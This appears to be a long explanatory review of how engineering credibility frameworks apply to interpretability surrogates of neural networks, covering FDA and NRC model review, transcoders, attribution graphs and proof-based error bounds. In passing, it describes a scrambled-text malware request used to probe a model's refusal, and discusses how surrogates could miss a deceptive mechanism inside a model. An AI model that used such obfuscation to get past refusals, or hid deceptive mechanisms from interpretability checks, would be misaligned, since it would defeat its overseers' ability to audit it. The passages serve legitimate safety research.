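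The FDA guidance covers models based on physics or other known mechanisms. It excludes standalone machine learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*. A neural network that imitates a physics simulation arguably falls between the two groups, because the simulation is covered but the network is fitted to data.

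The FDA applied the same reasoning to AI in a January 2025 draft on medicines. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps. The first three define the question of interest, the context of use and the model risk, all adapted from V&V 40. The developer then plans how to establish the model's credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. The draft illustrates the first three steps with two invented cases:

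| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Context of use | The model alone identifies participants at low risk of a life-threatening reaction | The model inspects images of every vial, and staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Model influence | High | Low |
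| Decision consequence | High | High |
| Model risk | High | Medium |

The low rating for influence in the second case is debatable. If 50 vials in a batch of 10,000 contain too little and staff measure 20 vials at random, they have only about a 10% chance of finding one of the 50. They would soon find a fault that affected the whole batch, but the manufacturer depends almost entirely on the model to detect scattered faults.

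In place of V&V 40's 13 factors, the draft asks developers to describe the model's inputs, structure and training, and to show that the data are relevant, accurate, complete and traceable. It also warns that performance may change when new data differ from the training data. High-risk models need stricter performance criteria and more documentation, while the FDA may ask for very little information about some low-risk ones.

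If the model turns out to be inadequate, the developer doesn't have to abandon it. In the trial of drug A, a doctor could review every participant the model classifies as low-risk, which would reduce the model's influence. The developer could also test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, or restrict it to participants who resemble those in earlier trials.

Neither FDA document is legally binding, and the second was still listed as a draft on FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page in mid-2026. The draft doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, or AI used for internal work that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of studies.

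### Models of boiling in nuclear reactors

For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed one type of fitted model, formulas that predict when a critical boiling transition will happen in a reactor. At this transition, the power gets too high for boiling water to carry heat away from a fuel rod efficiently. The heat transfer drops sharply, and the rod's metal cladding may weaken or melt. Engineers fit the formulas to experiments on electrically heated rods.

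Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, turned the NRC's experience into a structured list of goals. A model is credible if the experimental data are sound, the engineers had good reasons for the formula and the way they fitted it, and they have measured its error properly. Each goal breaks down into smaller ones until the reviewer reaches something that evidence can settle. The framework then ranks the possible evidence and reports what NRC staff have usually accepted:

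| Goal | Weakest evidence listed | Usually accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the data used to measure the error | The same data that engineers used to fit the model | Separate data, usually 20% or 30% of the total |
| Cover the conditions of use with data | Plots of each input separately | Plots of every pair of inputs |
| Find conditions where the model is unsafe | Plots of the error against each input | The same plots; recent reviews add a search over three inputs at once |
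| Keep the model within its approved ranges | An analyst checks the results afterwards | The program reports an error, and sometimes stops |

Every model the framework covers is used to set a safety limit for reactor fuel, so the consequence of an error hardly varies between reviews. Unlike V&V 40, the framework can therefore list the usual levels of evidence.

The NRC approves each model for a stated range of each input, such as pressure or water flow, so the approved region is a box. Kaizer and colleagues call this box the "application domain" and use "expected domain" for the conditions in which the reactor will operate. One engineer compared the expected domain to a "hyper-jelly bean" because it has an irregular shape in six or more dimensions.

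The program that runs the model issues a warning only when a condition lies outside the box. It therefore gives no warning in a corner of the box that has no data, where the model might even predict a negative heat flux. For this reason, Kaizer and colleagues want data throughout the expected domain. Where data are sparse, engineers have to justify using the model, for example by showing that it errs on the safe side. Many of these models predict that no heat can be removed safely at zero flow. Still water actually removes a good deal of heat by boiling, so the prediction is safe even without measurements.

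Plotting inputs in pairs can miss a gap in the data. Suppose pressure, flow and temperature can each be low or high, and the engineers have data only for the combinations where all three are low or exactly two are high. Plots of any two inputs show data in all four corners, yet four of the eight combinations are untested. With six inputs, there are 15 plots, and all of them could look complete. The search over three inputs has already found several regions where models were unsafe and needed more analysis or testing.

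Under the framework, engineers should also measure the model's error by using the model as they would in a safety analysis. In an experiment, they can see which rod overheats, and several may overheat at once. In a safety analysis, they don't know where overheating will occur, so a program calculates the margin throughout the fuel assembly and reports the smallest one. A fair test therefore compares that smallest margin with the experiment, instead of giving the model the location where the rod overheated.

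If the errors differ between groups of experiments, such as those with different heating patterns along the rods, the engineers use the group with the worst errors to set the model's uncertainty, then calculate a safety limit using the 95/95 criterion. Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. At the usual 5% significance level, 14 independent tests have a 51% chance of showing at least one difference that isn't real.

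The NRC published the framework for comment in March 2019, and its website still lists it as a draft. The document records what reviewers have accepted and creates no new legal requirements.

### When analysis replaces an aircraft test

Aviation authorities also accept calculations in place of some tests, which is called certification by analysis. The rule on proof of structure, described in the first section, allows analysis only where experience has shown the method to be reliable. For aircraft seats, section 25.562 of the US federal aviation regulations requires two crash tests or a rational analysis based on crash tests of a similar seat. One test is mainly downward, with a peak deceleration of at least 14g, and the other is forward, with a peak of at least 16g.

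A manufacturer that has crash-tested one seat can simulate a modified version instead of crash-testing it. Suppose the test measured a load of 1,100 pounds on the dummy's spine and the simulation of that test gave 1,040. For the modified seat, the simulation predicts 1,250 pounds. If this prediction is too low by the same proportion, the true load is about 1,320 pounds, which is below the limit of 1,500.

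This argument works only if the two seats deform in the same way. If the modified seat's legs buckle and the original's didn't, the first test is of little use for estimating the simulation's error. The rule addresses this by requiring a similar seat, but engineers and the authority still have to agree on what counts as similar.

### The role of expert judgement

V&V 40 gives no formula for rating the risk and no minimum level for any credibility factor. Its scope states that it isn't a quantitative method and that practitioners should use "sound engineering judgment". Two competent teams could therefore rate the same model differently. Members of a single team did so in Sandia's trials of its own maturity scores. A manufacturer has a commercial reason to rate the risk low, since a lower rating means less work.

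The committee left these choices open on purpose. *Credibility is Everything* (Baloyi, 2022) reports an explanation by Linda Knudsen, an engineer who worked on the tibial tray example. She said that NASA's standard prescribes a level for each activity at each level of risk, which suits aerospace. For medical devices, the committee thought that each organisation should be responsible for determining and communicating its own risk. The framework is meant to make people think about the evidence they need and discuss it properly. Knudsen was referring to the 2008 edition of the standard. In the current edition, each project sets its own minimum levels, so the two approaches are now closer than her comparison suggests.

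Fixed levels would also involve judgement, because a committee would have to choose them without knowing the device. A stronger defence of V&V 40 is that engineers state their ratings and goals before they see the results, so a reviewer can challenge them early. The FDA's draft strongly encourages developers to discuss the model risk and the plan with the agency at that stage. Setting the goals early makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing test, but it doesn't show that the original standard was high enough.

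Nuclear reviewers can compare a new model with many earlier ones. They have no precise rule for how much data is enough, so they generally accept a data density similar to that of models already approved. Following precedent makes their decisions more consistent, but if earlier reviewers overlooked a kind of error, later reviewers may overlook it too.

### Machine learning and the VVUQ 70 subcommittee

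Joshua Kaizer, first author of the NRC framework, now makes a similar criticism of credibility frameworks in general. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Kaizer (2025) argues that most existing frameworks are themselves "data-driven" because they rely on past experience and expert judgement. They may therefore miss errors that nobody has encountered before. Kaizer also chairs VVUQ 70, ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, which has made a credibility framework for machine-learned models its priority.

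Kaizer proposes starting from axioms, basic statements that must be true of any credible model, and working out what follows from them. A reviewer then checks whether the developer can reasonably demonstrate that each axiom holds. This approach aims to cover every possible modelling error, including those that have never occurred. It applies only to models that predict physical values, such as temperature or stress, which keeps it specific enough to be useful to engineers.

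A shared framework would treat physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which engineers have knowledge beyond what is in the current data. In the dropped-ball example from the section on validation domains, that extra knowledge was the physics of air resistance. Engineers would have to state and defend that knowledge, while someone with only a formula fitted to the measured drops would have to collect data from higher ones.

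This view is compatible with Viceconti and colleagues' argument that learned predictors need different treatment. Such predictors lack the known mechanisms that serve as the extra information in Kaizer's special case. Under the same framework, a learned model could therefore need much more data than a physics-based one.

The axioms could make it easier to see which assumption a disagreement is about, but reviewers would still need expert judgement to decide what counts as a reasonable demonstration. Trials on real models, preferably ones with faults that the reviewers don't know about, could test whether applying the axioms reveals errors that experienced reviewers miss.

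As of December 2026, ASME doesn't appear to have published a machine learning standard from its VVUQ 70 subcommittee. ASME's *VVUQ Standards Portfolio* of March 2026 lists none, and the *In-Person Committee Meeting Schedule* shows that the subcommittee planned to meet in May 2026. Until a standard is published, an engineer with a learned surrogate can rate risk as V&V 40 does, but has to work out which checks should replace those designed for models that solve physical equations.

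## What verification and validation mean for simplified models of neural networks

Engineers build surrogates because their simulations are slow, while interpretability researchers build them to understand how neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) reserves "surrogate" for emulators of simulations and calls the other kind "interpretable proxies".

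An interpretability surrogate can be far larger than its reference model. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate for a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The surrogate has about 94 billion, calculated from its published dimensions. It is simpler only in that few of its features are active at once, 360 of 1.2 million for each piece of text.

### From activations to replacement models

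A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Each token has a list of numbers, called activations, which the network updates layer by layer. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated concepts, probably because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

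A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's activations in terms of features that are easier to label. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes how an encoder calculates a score for each of many features, the program keeps the few highest scores, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from them. Suppose the activations are (3, 4.1) and the features point in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The scores are then 3, 4.1 and 5.08. Keeping only the third feature gives (3.05, 4.06), which is close to the original. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

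A transcoder rebuilds an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads the activations at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $\boldsymbol{a}^{k}$ for the feature scores at layer $k$ and $W^{k\to l}$ for the decoder from layer $k$ to layer $l$, the rebuilt output at layer $l$ is

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{y}}^{l}=\sum_{k\le l}W^{k\to l}\boldsymbol{a}^{k}$$

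In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a replacement model by swapping every MLP in the original network for its reconstruction by cross-layer transcoders. The replacement model's errors can build up from layer to layer, so they built a local replacement model to study a single prompt. This version freezes the attention patterns from the original network's run and adds back the error at each layer, so that it matches the network exactly on that prompt (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). From it, the researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to other features and to the output.

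| Surrogate | What it approximates | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one point in the network | The part it can't rebuild, and how the network computed the activations |
| Transcoder | One MLP | The MLP's own neurons, and the part of the output it can't rebuild |
| Cross-layer transcoder | All the MLPs together | Also some of the intermediate steps between layers |
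| Replacement model | The whole network, with attention intact | Everything the transcoders failed to rebuild |
| Local replacement model | The network on one prompt | How the attention patterns arose, and behaviour on other prompts |

To produce an explanation that people can read, researchers make further approximations by pruning the graph, grouping similar features and labelling the groups. For one prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues' pruned graphs ranged from 236 nodes down to 27, and a score for how much of the computation they cover fell from 0.87 to 0.58 as the graphs shrank. The researchers chose not to measure how much the final simplified diagrams cover, because these leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting. Labels can also be wrong. Working only from example texts, the researchers at first thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, but it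 represented only the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9.

### Two ways to apply the engineering terms

Comparing a surrogate with its network can count as either validation or verification, depending on the network's role:

| | Network as the real system | Network as the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the program calculate the surrogate and the graph correctly? | Does the surrogate reproduce the network's outputs? |
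| Validation | Does the surrogate reproduce the network's outputs on the intended prompts? | Do the claimed mechanisms hold when researchers intervene in the network? |

If we treat the network as the real system, a basic validation test is to run the network and the replacement model on new prompts from the intended use and count how often they predict the same token. For verification, we can check the local replacement model, which adds the errors back so that every activation must equal the network's. Any difference beyond rounding indicates a coding mistake, as a mismatch with a manufactured solution does.

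If the network is the reference model, checking that the simplified model agrees with it resembles verification, because ASME counts a surrogate's departure from its reference model as a numerical error. Validation then means testing the simplified model's explanation of the network. Suppose a graph indicates that feature A activates feature B, which makes a certain word more likely. To test this, researchers suppress A in the network itself and check whether B weakens and the word becomes less likely.

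The second reading suits explanations better because people use them to learn about mechanisms. The first reading can accommodate the same evidence if its users treat the response to interventions as another output to compare. The danger is reporting matching outputs as a "validated" explanation. Suppose a network copies the first of two numbers and its surrogate copies the second. If the two numbers are equal in every test prompt, the outputs always match, but the surrogate's explanation is always wrong. Changing only the first number would reveal the mistake.

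*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) comes close to treating matching outputs as proof of matching computation. It found none of what it calls extractive circuits in a network with 0.6 billion parameters. Its surrogate, a replacement model, had predicted the same token as the network in 98.7% of cases, so the paper concluded that a poor surrogate could not explain the missing circuits. But a surrogate can arrive at the same token in a different way, so the circuits might still exist in the network. Interventions in the network itself would be better evidence.

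Neither test shows that the network's answers are right. Researchers could explain perfectly how a network reaches a wrong diagnosis.

### What is easier than in physics, and what is harder

In the heat exchanger example, imprecise thermometers could hide the model's error. Researchers studying a neural network avoid this problem because they can run the network on any input and read every activation exactly, apart from rounding. In V&V 20's terms, the measurement uncertainty is zero, so the comparison error is the surrogate's actual error on that input. Researchers can also repeat a run with one activation changed, while an engineer can rarely change one internal force in a real bracket without changing anything else.

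It is hard to draw conclusions about prompts that were not tested. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible prompts of ten tokens. An engineer who has tested drops from 40 and 60 m can interpolate to 50 m, but no prompt lies halfway between two others, and adding the word "not" can reverse a prompt's meaning. Engineers could instead measure distances between activations, but activations have thousands of dimensions, and distance is a poor guide to similarity in such spaces.

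Physical laws can justify predictions outside the tested conditions, as conservation of energy did for the falling balls. Jakeman and colleagues advise developers to use conservation laws and known symmetries when choosing a model's structure. A neural network's equations are fully known, but they contain billions of fitted weights, and no comparable law implies that the mechanism that produced one answer will also produce the next.

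Researchers also haven't agreed on a quantity of interest. They may compare activations, the most likely token, the probabilities of all tokens, or the effects of interventions. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same error and the same number of active features while preserving different information. For example, two prompts might have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One reconstruction returns (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and the other returns (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both have a total squared error of 0.25. If the first number indicates a harmful request, only the second reconstruction fully preserves that information.

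The choice of measure can change which surrogate looks better. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and trained a linear correction to their output. The resulting model matched the original network's token probabilities more closely than a model built from transcoders did, but it reconstructed the MLP outputs considerably less accurately.

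### How closely the surrogates match

Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement model on an 18-layer language model. The largest version, with 10 million features, predicted the same next token as the language model on 50% of varied prompts. They used only prompts on which the language model was correct but less than 80% confident, so agreement would probably be higher on easier text. This selection also excluded cases where the language model was wrong, which are often the ones safety researchers want to explain.

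They also scored the attribution graphs for completeness and replacement. When a transcoder fails to reconstruct part of an MLP's output, the graph represents the missing part as an error node, which affects other nodes but is itself unexplained. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt entirely through features.

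The two scores are closely related. Imagine tracing influence backwards from the output, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share. The trace ends at either a token of the prompt or an error node. The replacement score $R$ is the probability that it ends at a token, and the completeness score $C$ is the average probability that a step avoids an error node. If the trace takes $N$ steps on average,

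$$1-R=N(1-C)$$

On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder, and 0.78 and 0.37 for separate transcoders at each layer. The formula gives an average of about 2.0 steps for the cross-layer transcoder and 2.9 for the separate ones. Most of the improvement in replacement score came from shorter chains, since a completeness of 0.78 with 2.0 steps would give a score of 0.57.

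Shorter chains are easier to read, but the network may use longer ones. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the separate transcoders produced a seven-step chain of similar features activating one another, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed the chain into its first layer. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the simpler graph is unfaithful to the network if the network really has such a chain. A model can therefore have a higher replacement score but describe the mechanism less faithfully.

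Zhuo and colleagues applied the same scores to Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, on 100 prompts. Their method fixes the total number of active features for each token but lets the program distribute them among the layers. It scored 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, and its features left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained on average. A version based on Anthropic's recipe left 32% unexplained, the most of the four they compared, yet had the second-highest replacement score, 0.589. It used 452 active features for each token instead of 360, which gave influence more paths to the output that avoided error nodes.

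*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) replaced the attention layers as well as the MLPs. On randomly sampled data, each replacement layer explained more than 60% of the variance in the original layer's output. The chosen move is a natural quantity of interest in chess, but explained variance doesn't measure how often the network with replacement layers would choose the same move as the original.

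### Testing the mechanism

Interventions on the addition problem 36 + 59 tested the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In that graph, one set of features works out the last digit and another the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the tens digit. This supports the idea of two separate paths. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91, so the graph captured the general structure but not the exact effect.

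On 20 prompts for the 18-layer model, they switched off each feature in turn and compared the effects on other features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. However, they acknowledge that their intervention method nearly guarantees the expected result for direct connections between features, so such tests are informative mainly about whether effects also appear further along the chain. In the case studies, they usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Stating the layers and the predicted effect beforehand would be a harder test, like the blind predictions that Sandia requires for its highest validation level.

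In a broader test, researchers changed activations in both the network and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders rebuilt the activations more accurately but responded slightly less faithfully to these changes, so an engineer should not treat the two kinds of test as equivalent.

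Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how an MLP and its transcoder respond to very small changes in their input. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the similarity was about 0.3. Features that closely matched single neurons accounted for nearly all of that similarity, and the remaining features alone reached only about 0.05. The study mostly covers single-layer transcoders, and its measure doesn't cover large interventions.

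They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 32,000 features, 30% of the features in one transcoder closely matched a feature in the other. With a million features, only about 2% did, although these were active more often than the rest. Stress surrogates that predict the same stresses are equally useful even if their internal weights differ. But if two explanations break the same computation into different features, at most one can be the true description of its parts, though either might still give useful leads.

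### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that a surrogate can match its network on familiar data and diverge from it elsewhere. They trained small two-layer networks to match brackets in sequences such as ([]){}, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to ten deep. The networks handled new arrangements of brackets almost perfectly and were right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting.

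The researchers then simplified the second attention layer. In one method, they used the singular value decomposition to keep only the directions that accounted for most of the variation in 1,000 training sequences. Engineers use the same decomposition to extract the main patterns from stored simulations. With four of the original 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements, but it often failed on new arrangements where the original succeeded. The main directions seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but not the finer distinctions that the network needed for unfamiliar sequences.

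A different simplification made each token attend only to its highest-scoring match. It was faithful on new arrangements, but it did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the network's performance. A surrogate can therefore do better or worse than the original under new conditions, and passing one test on unfamiliar data doesn't guarantee passing another.

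Friedman and colleagues also trained somewhat larger networks to complete Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on other programming languages, but no less often on more deeply nested Java. The gap between languages was largest when the network had to copy a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. The networks were still small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

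Later work on larger models has found similar problems. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for malicious software. The model refused, but almost all the graph's nodes for the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the cause of the refusal. Even on ordinary prompts, the layers of their replacement model receive unfamiliar inputs, because they were trained only on the network's own activations but run on the imperfect output of earlier replaced layers.

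*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used reconstruction error as a warning sign. It adjusted the features of CLIP, a model that links images with text, to improve image classification. The adjustments helped on images that the surrogate, a sparse autoencoder, represented well, but could make classification worse on other kinds. Skipping the adjustments when reconstruction error was high prevented much of that harm and kept most of the gains elsewhere. Researchers can apply this check to every input because it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. But it detects only activations that the surrogate reconstructs poorly, and a surrogate can reconstruct activations well while misrepresenting the network's mechanism.

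Much of the evidence still comes from data similar to the training data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a billion evaluation tokens, all from the training distribution. Zhuo and colleagues also drew their test prompts from the training distribution. When measuring reconstruction, they excluded tokens with extreme activations, nearly all of which were the first token of a text. These choices are reasonable for comparing training methods, but they leave the surrogate's accuracy on unusual prompts unmeasured.

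### Suggesting hypotheses and supporting safety claims

Ameisen and colleagues have a good defence against many of these objections. They use attribution graphs to suggest hypotheses and then test them in the network itself. If a graph points to the wrong feature, the intervention doesn't have the predicted effect and the researchers lose some time. A surrogate that agrees with the network only half the time may be good enough for choosing hypotheses to test, just as engineers can use a crude stress surrogate to choose which load cases to check with a better simulation.

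V&V 40 requires a stated context of use, which shows how far this defence extends. For example, the question might be why a network refused one particular request. The surrogate is used to propose features to test, and the answer is based on interventions in the network. The evidence supports a claim about that request, and tests on similar requests could extend the claim.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that a network has no mechanism for deceiving its users. The claim covers every conversation the network might have, and the developer relies on the surrogate to reveal any such mechanism. Researchers can test only the hypotheses they draw from the graph, so they would miss a mechanism that it leaves out.

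Attribution graphs can miss part of a mechanism because they don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked that option as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The graphs also normally include only active features, although inactive ones can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, recognising a familiar name suppresses features that represent being unable to answer, and when this happens by mistake, the model may make up an answer.

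Error nodes can also hide a mechanism. At a replacement score of 0.617, 38% of the influence on the output starts from error nodes. That share is not the probability of missing a deceptive mechanism, which could lie wholly inside or wholly outside the explained part. A developer who inspected a thousand such graphs and found no sign of deception would still have no direct evidence about what produced the errors.

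## What error bounds and stated limits would require of interpretability surrogates

Engineers can often bound a reduced-order model's error by combining the residual with a stability constant, or estimate the error in one output by combining the residual with an adjoint solution. All three quantities have rough counterparts in a neural network. The residual corresponds to the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the network's activations and the surrogate's version of them. The stability constant corresponds to the Lipschitz constant, which is the most an output can change per unit of change in its input. The adjoint solution corresponds to the gradient of the output with respect to the activations.

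### A small example

Suppose the last step of a network calculates its output from two activations:

$$y=2\max(h_1,0)+5\max(h_2,0)$$

The network's activations are (1.0, −0.1), so its output is 2.0. The surrogate reconstructs them as (0.9, 0.2), which gives 2.8, an error of +0.8.

At the network's activations, the gradient is (2, 0), because the second unit is inactive and a tiny change to it wouldn't affect the output. Multiplying this gradient by the reconstruction error of (−0.1, 0.3) gives an estimate of −0.2. An engineer using that estimate would think the output was slightly too low, when it is 40% too high. At the surrogate's activations, the gradient is (2, 5) and the estimate is +1.3, which has the right sign but is too large. The adjoint identity is exact only for linear problems, and here the reconstruction error activates a unit that is inactive in the network.

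The Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{2^2+5^2}\approx5.4$ and the reconstruction error has a length of 0.32, so the output error is at most about 1.7. This bound holds, with an effectivity of about 2.1. The bound can be much looser, since a reconstruction of (1.0, −0.42) would be just as far from the network's activations but give exactly the right output.

Researchers do not need an error bound for a single prompt. An engineer can compute a residual without solving the reference model, but a researcher has to run the network to get the activations that the surrogate reconstructs. The researcher can then finish the run with the reconstructed activations and compare the output with the original to get the exact error. Bounds are useful for claims about prompts that nobody has run.

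A small reconstruction error is also weaker evidence than a small residual. If a stable system of equations has a residual of zero, the solution is correct. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations vary along only one direction, infinitely many sparse autoencoders reconstruct them perfectly, and two of these can have almost unrelated features. For example, two features tilted 80° to either side of that direction can be added to reproduce it, because their sideways parts cancel. Another pair, tilted in a perpendicular plane, works equally well, but its features have a similarity of only 0.03 to those in the first pair. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that when training compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while features from different random starts were barely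 more similar than expected by chance.

### Why the bounds grow with depth

When a surrogate replaces many layers, each layer receives the errors of the layers before it and adds its own. If layer $l$ has Lipschitz constant $K_l$ and its replacement adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_l$, the accumulated error satisfies

$$e_l\le K_l\,e_{l-1}+\varepsilon_l$$

If 36 layers each add an error of 0.01 and multiply incoming error by at most 1, the final bound is 0.36. If the factor is 1.1, the bound is about 3, and if it is 2, the bound is nearly 700 million. Factors above 1 are hard to avoid because each layer adds its output to its input. The bound also assumes that every error points in the direction the next layer amplifies most, which real errors rarely do.

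Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to keep Lipschitz constants small during training. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so they had to modify it. With a bound below 10, their 145-million-parameter language model predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match an ordinary model's 39.4%, they had to let the bound rise to $10^{264}$, which is mathematically correct but useless for certification. The largest activation in that model was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, so its actual behaviour was far from the worst case.

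### Proofs that use an explanation

A researcher who understands how a network works can sometimes avoid these worst cases. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small networks into proofs of the networks' accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as writing a program that takes the network's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case limit on performance.

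Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks, each with a single attention layer, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They found that the networks all worked in much the same way. Each network attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies whatever it attends to.

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible sequences. A shorter proof uses the network's structure. A mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the most harmful of them would alone, so the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves about 87,000 combinations. The shortest proofs also use the attention pattern. With a factor of 3.4, three numbers that are each at least 3 below the largest together get at most about 7% of the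 attention, so the proof can treat all such numbers as one worst case.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than 5 percentage points. The second makes it only 16 times shorter and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. Better understanding also improves the guarantee without changing the proof's length. Knowing which of two parts of the calculation hardly varies made it possible to add them more carefully, which raised the guarantee of the shortest proof from 35% to 70%.

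The guarantees concern the network's accuracy rather than a surrogate's fidelity, but a short proof of a tight bound is evidence that the explanation it relies on is right. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used this test to compare explanations of networks trained on an algebraic task. The paper argues that earlier explanations were incomplete, and its own explanation gave shorter proofs of tighter bounds than they did.

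Even in these tiny networks, small errors were enough to make a guarantee trivial. When Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

They also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a surrogate that reconstructs many layers from one shared set of features. The proof follows the layer-by-layer formula above. The method gave a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer of a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, but not for the whole model.

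### Guarantees for larger networks

Most other recent work gives up on covering all inputs and proves something about a small region around a known one.

| Work | What the guarantee covers | Largest network |
|---|---|---|
| Hadad and colleagues | Agreement between a circuit and its network | Small image classifiers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which token an attention head attends to most | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters |
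| Ladner and Althoff | Reconstruction error of one surrogate layer | Gemma 2 2B, 2.6 billion parameters |

A circuit is the part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for a behaviour. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, fed the same image to a network and its circuit and used a verification program to check whether their outputs stayed within a set tolerance of each other for all small changes to the pixels. Circuits checked only on sampled images stayed within the tolerance for all such changes in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with the verifier always stayed within it and were only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, the average circuit grew from 13 to 16 neurons, but finding it took ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

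*Certified Circuits* (2026) uses random perturbations to give a statistical guarantee that the choice of components in a circuit would stay the same after a limited number of edits to the dataset used to find it. The guarantee covers the circuit's stability but not whether the circuit is a correct explanation.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models. Earlier research had assigned two attention heads in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) the same role, spotting repeated words. Under tiny changes to the input, one head kept its target in all 60 test prompts and the other in only one, a difference that ordinary inspection had missed. But the regions tested on GPT-2 extended at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest single-token change, so they contained no other sentence. For deeper layers, the method also relies on a sampled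 estimate of one error term, multiplied by a safety factor, so an auditor should treat those results as estimates rather than bounds.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose regions that contain other sentences. They replaced words with synonyms, recorded the network's activations for each version and drew a box around them. A verifier then bounded the surrogate's error everywhere in the box, one layer at a time. In layer 1 of Llama 3.2 1B, the typical worst-case error in any single activation was between 0.06 and 0.23 with one synonym replaced, and between 0.19 and 1.9 with the whole sentence rephrased. The errors grew in later layers, and the lower bounds grew too, so loose bounds weren't the only cause.

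Training the surrogate for verification cut its error bound in layer 6 of GPT-2 by about 90%, but the typical bound was still about 50. The boxes in that layer typically extended only 0.7 from their centres, so a surrogate that always returned the centre of the box would have had a far smaller worst-case error. Extending the guarantee to the whole network would also require boxes about five times larger in layer 6.

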